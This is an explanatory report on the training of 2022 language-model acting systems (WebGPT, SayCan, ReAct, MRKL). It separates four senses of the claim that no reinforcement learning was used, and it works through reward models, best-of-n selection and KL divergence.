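# What "no reinforcement learning on the language model" meant in the acting systems of 2022

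## What the phrase claims and the terms needed to check it

Between December 2021 and the end of 2022, several research groups connected large language models, which are programs trained to continue a piece of text, to web browsers, software tools and robots. OpenAI built WebGPT, which searches the web and answers questions with references. Google built SayCan, which picks the steps a kitchen robot should take. AI21 Labs built MRKL, which sends arithmetic to a calculator. A group from Princeton and Google built ReAct, which looks up facts on Wikipedia and plays text-based games. WebGPT came out some months before the others, but this report includes it because it has the same basic design and the ReAct team compared their system to it.

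People often say that the acting systems of 2022 involved no reinforcement learning on the language model. They mean at least four different things by this, and some of those are false for some of the systems. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward, in which the model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the confusion. It contrasts its method, which steers a model with a few worked examples, with WebGPT, which it says "uses imitation and reinforcement learning instead of prompting", and it repeats the point in its discussion of related work. That description is true of the WebGPT research project but not of the models called WebGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives that name to three models, none of which were trained with RL. They learned from recordings of people browsing,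 and a separate model then picked the best of several answers. The OpenAI team also trained RL versions and reported on them, but left them out of the main evaluation because RL added little once the separate model was picking the answers.

### From text to action and back

A language model on its own only produces text. An acting system adds a loop that turns the text into actions (searches, clicks, tool calls, robot skills) and returns the results to the model.

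One of the worked examples that Yao and colleagues wrote for their model shows the loop. The question is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. The example opens with a line of prose that plans the search, followed by the action "Search[Colorado orogeny]". An ordinary program reads the action, queries Wikipedia and adds the opening of the article below it as an observation. The opening doesn't answer the question, so the next action looks up "eastern sector" in the same article, and the observation names the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns an ambiguous title, so the next action searches for the High Plains in the United States. That search returns a passage with the figures 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and a "Finish" action with those figures ends the loop.

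Given a new question, the model continues the text in the same format. At every step it receives text and writes what comes next, and the program around it turns that text into actions. WebGPT's program, for instance, accepts a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. It ignores anything else the model writes, though the attempt still uses up one of a limited number of moves. At each step, ReAct's model sees the whole transcript so far, while WebGPT's model sees only a written summary of the current state.

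### Training that changes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training changes. The largest WebGPT model has 175 billion of them.

*Pretraining* trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. WebGPT's underlying model, GPT-3, learned this way, largely from web pages. *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that specialists regard pretraining as a form of imitation because the model learns to reproduce human writing.

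*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of a pretrained model on example outputs that it learns to reproduce. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired labelers to write good responses to about 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). When the examples are recorded actions, the procedure is called *behavior cloning* (BC). For WebGPT, people gave about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the text browser, and GPT-3 learned to issue the same commands.

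*Reinforcement learning* changes a model's weights so that the actions it tries earn more reward. It requires a way to score outcomes, but no demonstrations of the right action. WebShop, a simulated online shop on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, comes with an agent that first learned by imitating 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions. The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on 10,587 instructions, with a reward based on how well the product it bought matched the instruction.

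A shop can compute that kind of score automatically. No formula grades an explanation of why some words count as rude, which is the sort of question WebGPT had to answer. A *reward model* fills the gap: it is a model trained on human comparisons to give an output a score. Nakano and colleagues showed people pairs of answers to the same question, asked which was better, and trained on about 16,000 of these judgments. They scaled the scores so that a difference between two of them translates into a probability:

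P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, people should prefer that answer about 73% of the time. Reward models are trained by supervised learning, with human judgments as the labels, so a system can contain one even if no RL was used.

A reward model is commonly used in two ways. The first is to run RL with its score as the reward, which is what RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means in the strict sense. OpenAI's teams did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for InstructGPT and in the WebGPT runs that they set aside. The second is *best-of-n*, or rejection sampling, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest WebGPT model writes 64 answers to a question and returns the highest-scoring one, and its weights don't change.

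Some writers use "RLHF" loosely for any training on human ratings, and this has misled careful people. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher corrects their own mistake of taking OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model, when OpenAI had made it by supervised fine-tuning.

A *value function* is also a learned score, but instead of rating a finished output, as a reward model does, it estimates the reward to expect from a given state. In SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a robot skill earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so the value function estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. The value of "pick up the apple" is high when the robot's camera shows an apple and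 low when the robot is crossing an empty floor.

### Steering without changing the weights

A *frozen* model is one whose weights nobody changes while building the acting system. In ReAct's main experiments, the frozen model is PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. The term does not cover the model's earlier training, and forgetting this causes much of the confusion.

*Prompting* steers a frozen model with instructions or worked examples in its input. For one set of Wikipedia questions, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM six worked examples and found that adding more did not help.

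*Prompt tuning* learns a few input vectors (lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt) while the model's own weights stay frozen. It learns them by gradient descent, the usual procedure of repeated small corrections. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) learned ten such vectors to make a model with 7 billion weights extract the numbers and the operation from an arithmetic word problem. "They trained it" and "the model was frozen" are both fair descriptions of that work, which is one reason to ask what exactly the training changed.

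### Why anyone asked in 2022

For years RL had been the usual way to build an agent, a program that pursues an outcome through a sequence of actions. OpenAI built Gym, a standard set of game-like environments for RL, and then tried to turn the web and the computer into similar environments with World of Bits and Universe. Shunyu Yao, the first author of the ReAct paper, tells this history in the essay *The Second Half*. OpenAI's RL agents did very well at the video game Dota, but the approach never came close to solving web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain was no use in another. In Yao's view, these agents lacked the prior knowledge that a model gains from pretraining on language. Yao's *Research Statement* describes the practical difference as a few example trajectories in the prompt versus millions of RL training steps.

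Yao has a stake in that story, but the results in the ReAct paper support it. On WebShop, PaLM with a single worked example bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the agent trained by imitation and RL and 59.6% for expert humans. Some of PaLM's lead over the trained agent may come from its size, so the result is weaker evidence against RL as a method than it looks, but it is decent evidence that an acting system could do without RL on this task.

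The "no RL" claim also bears on whether a language model is a tool or an agent. If agents come from training on reward, a model that has only learned to predict text looks more like a tool, which answers when a person asks and has no outcome of its own to pursue. That view is harder to hold when a text predictor shops and searches over many steps. Such a system could be called a tool run in a loop, or an agent that never needed reward. Which description fits depends partly on whether the claim is true, and in which sense.

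Understanding AI credits RL with helping to enable the agentic systems that began to appear in the second half of 2024, so the facts about the 2022 systems do not apply to their successors.

### Four claims in one phrase

"No reinforcement learning on the language model" can mean any of the following:

- Task level: no RL changed this model's weights for this acting task.
- History level: no RL ever changed this model's weights, including before anyone built the acting system.
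- System level: RL trained no part of the acting system, the language model included.
- Selection level: no reward or rating selected the model's training data or its outputs.

The history-level claim implies the task-level claim, because training for the task is part of a model's history. The system-level claim, in the strict form given here, implies both. None of these implications holds in reverse, and none of the three claims implies the selection-level claim.

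Suppose someone runs OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in ReAct's loop with ReAct's worked examples. Nobody trains the model for the task, so the task-level claim is true. But according to OpenAI's model index, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the company had already trained the model with PPO against reward models, so the history-level claim is false.

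The history-level claim, that no RL was used on the language model, is true of SayCan, but the system-level claim, that no RL was used at all, is false. SayCan used PaLM, a pretrained model, without further training. It used RL to train the value functions that estimate whether the robot can carry out a step.

WebGPT passes the system-level test, setting aside the Bing search engine it calls, because OpenAI used RL on neither the language model nor the reward model in the versions it evaluated. It fails at the selection level because a user sees only the answer that the reward model scored highest. This selection step is also the fairest explanation for the mistake in the ReAct paper, since human preferences did shape WebGPT's answers and it is easy to assume they did so through RL.

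The selection-level claim can also be true when the system-level claim is false. Ahn and colleagues tested a version of SayCan's planner without the value functions, so that it chose the step PaLM gave the highest probability. If that planner ran on robot skills trained with RL, reward would play no part in selecting PaLM's outputs, but RL would have trained a large part of the robot.

### The questions to ask, in order

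To find out which claim is true of a system, it helps to order the questions so that each answer narrows the next question.

1. Which part of the system is the language model? SayCan has a planner, skill controllers and value functions, and a true statement about one of them easily turns into a false statement about another.
2. What training changed the model's weights for the task? The name of a project is a poor guide here, as WebGPT shows, because a team may train several versions and evaluate only some of them.
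3. If there was no such training, what did prompting supply? A handful of worked examples can fix the format of the actions, and it can also carry a good deal of human know-how about the task.
4. How had the model's makers trained it before? "Frozen" leaves this open, and for commercial models the answer may sit in a company's documentation and nowhere in the paper that describes the acting system.
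5. Did reward reach the model through its data? People can rate a model's outputs and then fine-tune it on the best ones, which uses human preferences to change the weights without any RL algorithm.
6. What follows? Even a complete training history leaves a further step to argue for, from how a model learned to whether it has goals.

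## Which part of the system is the language model: SayCan

SayCan ran on a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. If someone spilled a drink and asked for help, the robot would find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. Several learned models and a good deal of ordinary code produced that behavior. The claim that SayCan used no RL on the language model refers to only one of these parts, PaLM, which did not move the robot or receive camera images.

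### How SayCan chooses a step

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short English name such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". PaLM scores these names instead of writing a plan freely. A program puts the person's request into a prompt and has PaLM compute the probability of each name as the next piece of text. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the name's tokens, so a misspelling, or "a" where English needs "an", can distort a skill's score.

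The prompt also contains 17 worked examples, each with a request and a numbered plan that ends in "done". The team measured the effect of the examples by running 50 instructions through a text-only simulator with FLAN, the language model in SayCan's first version. With no examples, 10% of the plans were right and also stopped when they should. This rose to 64% with one example, 82% with four, and 88% with all 17. Many of the failures without examples were only failures to stop, since 52% of the plans made without examples were right when the test ignored the missing "done".

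PaLM's probabilities carry no information about whether there is a sponge within reach. For that, each skill has a second number, which Ahn and colleagues call an affordance: an estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and takes the largest product:

next skill = the skill with the highest P(name | request and steps so far) × P(success | current state, skill)

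The formula assumes that a skill that fails gets the robot no closer to fulfilling the request, and that a skill that succeeds gets it closer with a probability equal to PaLM's number. If so, the product is the chance that trying the skill will help. PaLM's number is a probability about text, so treating it as the chance that a step is useful is a convenient approximation.

Suppose someone asks for something to clean up a spill. A can is in front of the robot and a sponge is on a far counter. The numbers below are invented, except the 0.10 for "done", which the team set by hand.

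| Skill | PaLM's probability | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

With PaLM's scores alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge", and its gripper would close on nothing. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so the robot drives to the counter. The program adds that step to the prompt and computes every score again. With the sponge now in view, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.80 from PaLM and a 0.90 chance of success, and its product of 0.72 would be the highest. The loop runs until "done" has the highest product. Ahn and colleagues show a real decision of this kind, in which the language model ranked picking up the sponge first, but the robot went to find one instead because of the affordance scores.

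The loop returns only the name of the chosen skill to PaLM, so if the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken. Information about the kitchen enters through the affordances, and the team notes that the system handles it poorly when a skill fails despite a high score.

### How each part got its training

| Part | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
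| PaLM, 540 billion weights | scores the names of skills | pretraining, then frozen |
| Sentence encoder | turns a skill's name into numbers for the robot's own networks | pretraining, then frozen |
| Value function for picking | estimates whether a grasp can succeed | RL in simulation |
| Policy for picking | moves the arm | behavior cloning |
| "Go to" and "find" | drive the robot | conventional route planner, score from a distance formula |
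| "Put down" | releases the object | scripted motion, score fixed at 1 |
| "Done" | ends the plan | score fixed at 0.1 |

The value functions are the part of SayCan that RL trained. Ahn and colleagues used a method called MT-Opt, which is a form of temporal-difference learning. The network takes a camera image, the name of a skill and a possible movement of the robot, and returns a number Q between 0 and 1. The reward of 1 or 0 comes only at the end of an attempt. Earlier moments have no reward of their own, so training pulls the number for each moment toward the number for the next one:

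target for Q(state, movement) = reward + γ × Q(next state, next movement)

γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the network returns 0.9 once the fingers are around a can, training raises its number for the moment just before. After many attempts, even its numbers for the opening moments help predict how the attempt will end. The value of a state is the highest Q of any movement available in it.

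The robot did this practice in a simulator, where 3,000 processors generated attempts and another 3,000 computed the targets. A separate network made the simulated images look more like camera images. Demonstrations recorded in simulation supplied the first successes. These helped because the reward came only on success, so there was little to learn from until an attempt succeeded.

The raw values were not usable as probabilities, so the team rescaled them by hand. For picking, they treated a raw value of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain, with a straight line in between:

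chance of success = (raw value − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), kept between 0 and 1

A raw value of 0.23 thus becomes the 0.10 in the table of invented numbers, and 0.47 becomes 0.90.

### Which policies moved the arm

A value function only scores a skill, and a separate network, the policy, turns camera images into arm movements. Ahn and colleagues trained policies with both behavior cloning and RL, but for picking, according to their appendix, the actions came from behavior cloning and the value functions from RL. They explain that the cloned policies had higher success rates at that stage of data collection. The main text presents the two training methods as alternatives, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that an RL policy moved the arm in picking.

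The cloned policy learned from 68,000 demonstrations, which people gave over 11 months by steering ten robots with virtual-reality controllers. The team then let learned policies run on their own for 276,000 episodes and added the 12,000 successful ones to the training data. The policy was still trained by imitation, but success determined which of these episodes it imitated, somewhat as a reward would.

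Picking was the only skill in the main evaluation that used anything trained with RL. The team assumed that the robot knew where objects were, so "go to" and "find" only passed coordinates to a route planner. The driving score is meant to fall with distance to the target, up to a maximum of 100 meters, but an error in the printed formula makes it always equal 1. With the obvious correction, a target five meters away would score 0.95, so the score would still hardly vary within a kitchen. Another hand-written rule stops the robot from repeating a skill it has just completed.

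The team later added drawer skills, using cloned actions and another handwritten score that counts every drawer skill as possible when the robot is next to the drawers. SayCan planned all of its drawer tasks correctly but completed 33% of them. Most of the failures happened because the arm did not open a drawer far enough or close it fully. To include the new skills in planning, the team added a few names to the list and a few examples to the prompt, and left PaLM's weights unchanged.

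SayCan's value function for picking was learned in simulation alongside an RL policy, and it estimates how well that policy would do. A cloned policy does the actual picking, so the estimate only approximates the arm's chance of success. The approximation seems to have been good enough, since its main use in planning is to indicate whether the object is there to pick up.

### How much the RL added

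The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions, which ranged from single actions ("let go of the coke can") to long chores with several objects. Three human raters judged each result, and two had to agree. A plan counted as a success if the chosen skills were right for the instruction, even if the robot failed to carry them out. Execution counted as a success only if the robot did what the person had asked.

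Most of the figures below come from *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), Google's announcement of the version with PaLM. The free-text rows come from Ahn and colleagues, who had the language model write each step as free text and then used the sentence encoder to find the closest skill on the list.

| Planner | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM with affordances | 84% | 74% |
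| PaLM, free text, no affordances | 74% | not run |
| PaLM, scoring, no affordances | 67% | not run |
| FLAN with affordances | 70% | 61% |
| FLAN, free text, no affordances | 43% | not run |
| FLAN, scoring, no affordances | 38% | not run |
| Cloned policy given the request directly | 0% | 0% |

These results come from the mock kitchen where the robot's skills were trained and tuned. In the real kitchen, the execution success rate fell to 60%.

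The affordances raised planning success from 67% to 84% with PaLM and from 38% to 70% with FLAN, roughly halving the errors in both cases. The 17 points gained with PaLM can't all be credited to RL, because removing the affordances also removed the fixed scores and the rule against repeating a finished skill, neither of which came from RL. No experiment replaced only the value function for picking, so RL's share of the 17 points is unknown.

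Some results suggest that the handwritten parts of SayCan contributed to its performance. One group of 15 instructions listed the steps in order, such as picking up the apple and moving it to the trash. FLAN planned all of these correctly with affordances, 20% when it chose skills by score alone, and 73% when it wrote free text without affordances. So the language model had most of the information it needed, and scoring alone failed for another reason, probably because it got the steps in the wrong order. A rule against repeating finished skills would help with that even without a trained value function.

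The gap also narrows when PaLM plans in free text. Without any affordances, it planned 74% of the instructions, ten points below the full system. That is a difference of about ten instructions out of 101, so another set of requests might give a noticeably different result. FLAN with affordances did about as well or slightly worse, at 70%. On this evidence, a better language model helped the planner about as much as the affordances did.

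Matching free text to a skill can lose part of the request. Asked for a drink and a snack to recover from a workout, the model wrote "find a drink", and the matching step replaced that with the closest skill name, "find a coke can", which didn't reflect the request for something healthy. Scoring avoids this because the language model rates each skill given the whole request.

The affordances matter most where the right step depends on the robot's situation. Eleven instructions tested this by starting the robot at different points in a task, for example with the can already in its gripper. FLAN planned 64% of these correctly with affordances and 18% with scoring alone. PaLM, a much larger model, reached 36% by writing free text, so its size did not make up for the missing information. These results are the best evidence that the value function for picking helped, though the rule about finished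 skills probably mattered too.

The language model was just as necessary. When the team gave the request straight to the cloned policy, without a language model to break it into steps, the robot failed every time. When they first matched the request to the nearest known command, planning success rose only to 9%, all of it on requests for a single action. In the full system, the team attributes 65% of the remaining errors to the language model, PaLM, and 35% to the affordances, or about ten and six of the 101 instructions. The language model typically failed by stopping after the first of two objects or by mishandling "not", as in a request for something that isn't an apple.

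### The "language model" that the paper freezes

The sentence "We freeze the language model parameters during training" in the SayCan paper refers to the sentence encoder, not PaLM, so it doesn't show that PaLM was frozen. It appears in the description of the robot's skills. The encoder is a much smaller network that turns the name of a skill into a list of numbers, which the policy and the value function take as input so that one network can handle many skills. The encoder's weights stayed fixed while the team trained these two networks. The wording is also confusing in an appendix, where Ahn and colleagues write that "the LLM" embeds the instruction for the RL network, apparently meaning the encoder again. They do point out that the model that embeds skill names need not be the one that plans.

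The claim that SayCan used no reinforcement learning on PaLM is still true, but the evidence for it is in other passages. The algorithm only reads probabilities from the planning model and never changes any weights. In discussing related work, the team contrasts SayCan with methods that fine-tune a language model on rewards or rankings, and describes its own approach as working without additional training. Both the paper and the announcement list using the robot's experience to improve the language model as a question for future work.

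### Which language model, in which version

The first version of the paper, from April 2022, uses FLAN as the planner, a language model with 137 billion weights that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. SayCan switched to PaLM on August 16, 2022, according to the project's own notes, quoted in the forum post *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update* (2022). The change log in the second version of the paper also records the switch. Statements that SayCan planned 70% or 84% of the instructions correctly can therefore both be accurate, depending on which version of the paper they cite.

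PaLM had only pretraining, while FLAN was pretrained and then fine-tuned with supervision on instructions. The statement that SayCan's language model "was never fine-tuned" is therefore true of the August system, which used PaLM, but not of the April one, which used FLAN. Neither model had any RL. The conference proceedings list Brian Ichter as first author, so citations to Ichter et al. (2023) and Ahn et al. (2022) refer to the same work.

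### The tabletop version

Google also released code so that other people could try the method without a kitchen robot. In this version, a simulated arm picks up colored blocks and puts them on other blocks, in bowls or at marked spots on a table. GPT-3 replaces PaLM. A variant of CLIPort, a network that chooses one point in an image for grasping and another for letting go, replaces the skills. ViLD, an object detector that lists what is on the table, replaces the value functions, so a skill counts as possible if the objects it needs are there.

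In Google's notebook, a copy of which is online under the title *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, the arm learned by behavior cloning. A short script with access to the exact position of every block produced about 10,000 demonstrations, and the network learned to predict the script's grasping and releasing points. The environment has a reward function, but it always returns 0, with a note to fill it in later. ViLD and CLIP, the image-and-text model that CLIPort builds on, learned from labeled or captioned images.

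The notebook's code calls text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made by supervised fine-tuning, so no part of the tabletop version had RL training. A reader might well conclude otherwise, because the notebook describes the model as "GPT-3 (InstructGPT)", and InstructGPT is the name of the models that OpenAI trained with PPO. The engine is set on a single line, and changing it to text-davinci-003 would give the planner RL in its history without changing anything else about how the robot worked.

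### The four claims

The task-level claim is true of every version of SayCan. Each version adapted its language model (PaLM, FLAN or text-davinci-002) to robot planning with 17 examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

It is also true that these language models had no reinforcement learning in their earlier training, but SayCan can't establish this because it says almost nothing about how Google trained PaLM. Google only pretrained PaLM. It pretrained FLAN and then fine-tuned it with supervised learning, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002.

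The kitchen robot fails the system-level test only because its value function for picking was trained with RL. A cloned policy moved the arm and handwritten formulas scored the other skills, so RL had a smaller role than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. If PaLM's scores alone had chosen among the same cloned and scripted skills, the robot would have used no RL and would have planned 67% of the instructions correctly. The tabletop version passes the test as released.

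The selection-level claim is false of the kitchen robot. PaLM gave every skill a probability, and an estimate of expected reward then helped decide which skill the robot carried out. WebGPT's best-of-n also uses estimated reward to choose among finished answers, but SayCan uses it at every step and also counts the language model's probability. The 12,000 filtered episodes don't change this, because they trained the arm, not the language model. The claim is also false of the tabletop version. A detector does the selecting there without using a reward, but OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on data chosen partly by human ratings.

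## Which training changed the model's weights: WebGPT

Google built SayCan without changing PaLM's weights, but OpenAI changed GPT-3's weights to build WebGPT. OpenAI tried both imitation and RL on the same task, but the models it called WebGPT were trained only by imitation.

### The browser task

WebGPT has to find web pages relevant to a question, quote them, and write an answer of about a paragraph that the quotations support. OpenAI took most of the questions from ELI5, a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

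The summary that the model sees at each step contains the question, the visible part of the page and the model's past actions. The model can search, follow links, quote passages, find a phrase on the page, scroll or go back. The program stores each quotation with the title and domain of its page. Browsing stops when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on the number of actions (100 in the main evaluation) or on the total length of its quotations. The model then writes its answer, seeing only the question and the quotations.

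None of the commands can fill in a form or edit a page, which limits the risk of giving the model live access to the web. The program also hides some easy answers by removing Reddit and Quora from the search results and showing an error message in place of any page that contains ten consecutive words from the question or the reference answer.

### Four uses of human data

GPT-3 could read a page and summarize it, but it had not been trained on the browser's commands. Contractors therefore answered questions themselves in a graphical version of the browser, taking about 15 minutes per question. Behavior cloning on these 6,209 demonstrations was enough to produce a model that could use the web. Nakano and colleagues tested the largest behavior-cloned model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using a second copy of GPT-3 trained to extract short answers from its output. Together, the two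 models answered 69.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for a copy of GPT-3 trained in the same way but without browsing.

The reward model began as a copy of the BC model. OpenAI removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the network to produce a single number instead. Contractors produced the training data by comparing pairs of answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair and checking whether the references supported the claims. They gave detailed ratings, but the training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equal, and treated a tie as a 50% chance for either answer. Of 21,548 comparisons, about 16,000 were used for training and 5,500 for testing. The judgments were noisy, since two contractors agreed on a comparison 73% of the time. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data.

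For RL, OpenAI started from the BC model and gave it new questions, 90% from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA. In each attempt the model browsed and wrote an answer, and PPO used the reward model's score for that answer as the reward. A penalty at every token, computed from the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), kept the model close to the BC model. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates what people like, and training that pushes its score too high produces answers that score well but that people don't like.

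Browsing is slow, so after each attempt the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which made the training about twice as efficient with its samples. A round of PPO still took several hours. OpenAI stopped the largest model after 18 rounds, when it had moved about 12 nats from the BC model. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The fourth method, best-of-n, needed no further training. OpenAI tried it on both the BC model and the RL model, with 4, 16 or 64 answers per question.

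### Which models OpenAI called WebGPT

The main evaluation covers three models, all trained by behavior cloning. The model with 760 million weights generates 4 answers to each question, the one with 13 billion generates 16, and the one with 175 billion generates 64. A reward model of the same size then picks the best answer. OpenAI chose these combinations because they performed well for the computing power used on each question. Nakano and colleagues write that they left RL out "for simplicity", given how little it added to best-of-n selection.

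The paper states this recipe clearly, but a reader who skims can easily miss it. The introduction lists RL as one of the four main uses of the data, and the conclusion names it again among the methods the browser makes possible.

People compared the answers of the largest models in four ways. The last column converts each preference rate p to the reward model's scale with ln(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the formula that turns a difference in reward-model scores into a preference rate.

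| Comparison | How often people preferred the first | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| BC with best-of-64, against BC alone | 68% | 0.75 |
| RL, against BC alone | 58% | 0.32 |
| BC with best-of-64, against the human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
| BC with best-of-64, against the top Reddit answer | 69% | 0.80 |

On the converted scale, choosing the best of 64 answers raised the score more than twice as much as RL did. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised it by about 0.13. WebGPT reports no direct comparison between best-of-64 and a single answer from the RL model, but if scores add up across comparisons, the 0.43 difference means that people would prefer the best-of-64 answer about 61% of the time.

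WebGPT's win over the demonstrators is more informative than the Reddit comparison. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI stripped out the citations and hired new judges with minimal instructions, but the styles still differed, and many Reddit answers were written with little effort. The demonstrators used the same browser and worked under similar instructions. Nakano and colleagues argue that imitation alone should not beat the people it imitates more than half of the time, though a more consistent copy of them might. The same arithmetic supports this, since the BC model alone would win against the demonstrators about 37% of the time and the RL model about 45%, while the measured figure with best-of-64 is 56%. Human preferences therefore probably improved WebGPT's quality a lot without RL.

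WebGPT did less well on questions unlike those it had trained on. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of the largest model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Those scores are higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's.

### Why RL added less

RL and best-of-n used the same reward model, but their results differed partly because best-of-64 used more computation. It runs the model 64 times for every question, while a model trained with RL answers once. Nakano and colleagues do find RL useful when little computing power is available for each question.

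Many attempts also help because a web search may turn up a poor page for reasons that can't be predicted during training. With 64 attempts, the model visits many more sites, and the reward model scores the answers after the searches are done. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n, suggests the same reason why best-of-64 came out ahead, and adds that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost.

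The reward model may have worked better for choosing among answers than for training the language model with RL. It was trained mostly on answers from behavior-cloned (BC) models and best-of-n. RL moves the language model toward different kinds of answers, where the reward model has seen fewer examples and its errors are easier to exploit. RL also needs much more tuning than best-of-n, which has almost no settings.

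Nakano and colleagues offer two reasons why RL followed by best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone. Both methods optimize the same imperfect score, so adding the second brings less real improvement. RL also makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves little to gain from picking the best of 64.

The measured benefit of RL also depended on how good the BC model was. At first, RL seemed much further ahead of BC. OpenAI then tuned the BC model's number of passes through the demonstrations and its sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, and this alone closed much of the gap. With a less carefully tuned baseline, the paper could easily have reported a large benefit from RL.

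OpenAI tuned the BC model partly by its reward-model score, which usually kept rising after the model stopped improving at predicting held-out demonstrations. OpenAI therefore used the reward model to help choose which version of the BC weights to keep, before using it to choose among 64 sampled answers.

The result is weak evidence about RL in general because it comes from one browser, one reward model and a run of 18 rounds. At the two smaller sizes, a bug also gave the RL runs a different copy of the reward model from the one used for best-of-n, so the 175-billion-weight comparison is the most reliable.

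### Optimization without a change of weights

Selecting among answers changes what a user receives, much as training does. Suppose a model's answers are good half the time and the reward model can tell good from bad. With best-of-n, the user gets a bad answer only if all n attempts are bad, so the chance of a good answer is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 94% for n = 4. Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the model and the selection step together behave like a better model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, describes best-of-n in its appendix as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

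KL divergence gives a way to say how mild. Take the outputs that the new procedure produces, note for each how many times more likely it has become than under the original model, and average the logarithms:

KL = average of ln(new probability / original probability)

If a procedure returned only answers from the model's top 1/64, each of them would be 64 times as likely as before, and the divergence would be ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Best-of-64 has a somewhat smaller divergence, because the best of 64 attempts sometimes falls outside the top 1/64.

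The exact figure takes a few lines. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. The best of n attempts lands below a point u only if every attempt does, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single attempt. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Under this density the average of ln u is −1/n, so

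KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats. For the two smaller WebGPT models, it gives 0.64 nats with best-of-4 and 1.84 with best-of-16. Stiennon and colleagues include the formula in a table of their best-of-n models, which lists 3.2 for 64 samples.

For several years researchers used this formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that a model practically never gives the same answer twice. The model with one good and one bad answer breaks that assumption. Its true divergence can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 that is 8,064 × δ, so if no answer is likelier than one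 in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats. WebGPT writes whole paragraphs after a browsing session, so 3.17 nats should be very close to its true divergence.

RL moved the 175-billion-weight model about 12 nats, nearly four times as far, for less than half the gain in score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against using this distance to compare different methods. The figures don't show that RL optimized harder and wasted most of the effort, because a model can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

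Their experiment also bears on whether RL was bound to lose. Two of the three worked on WebGPT. To avoid paying for human labels, they let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β for constants that they fitted separately for each method, the large model's score followed

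best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

RL: d × (α − β·ln d)

Both curves rise, then fall once the smaller reward model stops being a good guide. RL needed far more divergence than selection to raise the score. But when the large model's score is plotted against the smaller model's, the two methods look much alike, and RL reaches the higher peak. The models in this study answered prompts without browsing, so the result does not apply directly to WebGPT, but it makes it unlikely that selection generally beats RL.

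Best-of-n also becomes impractical for large shifts, because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI points out that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per question. By the formula, matching the 12 nats of WebGPT's RL run would take more than 400,000, so moving a model that far requires training it.

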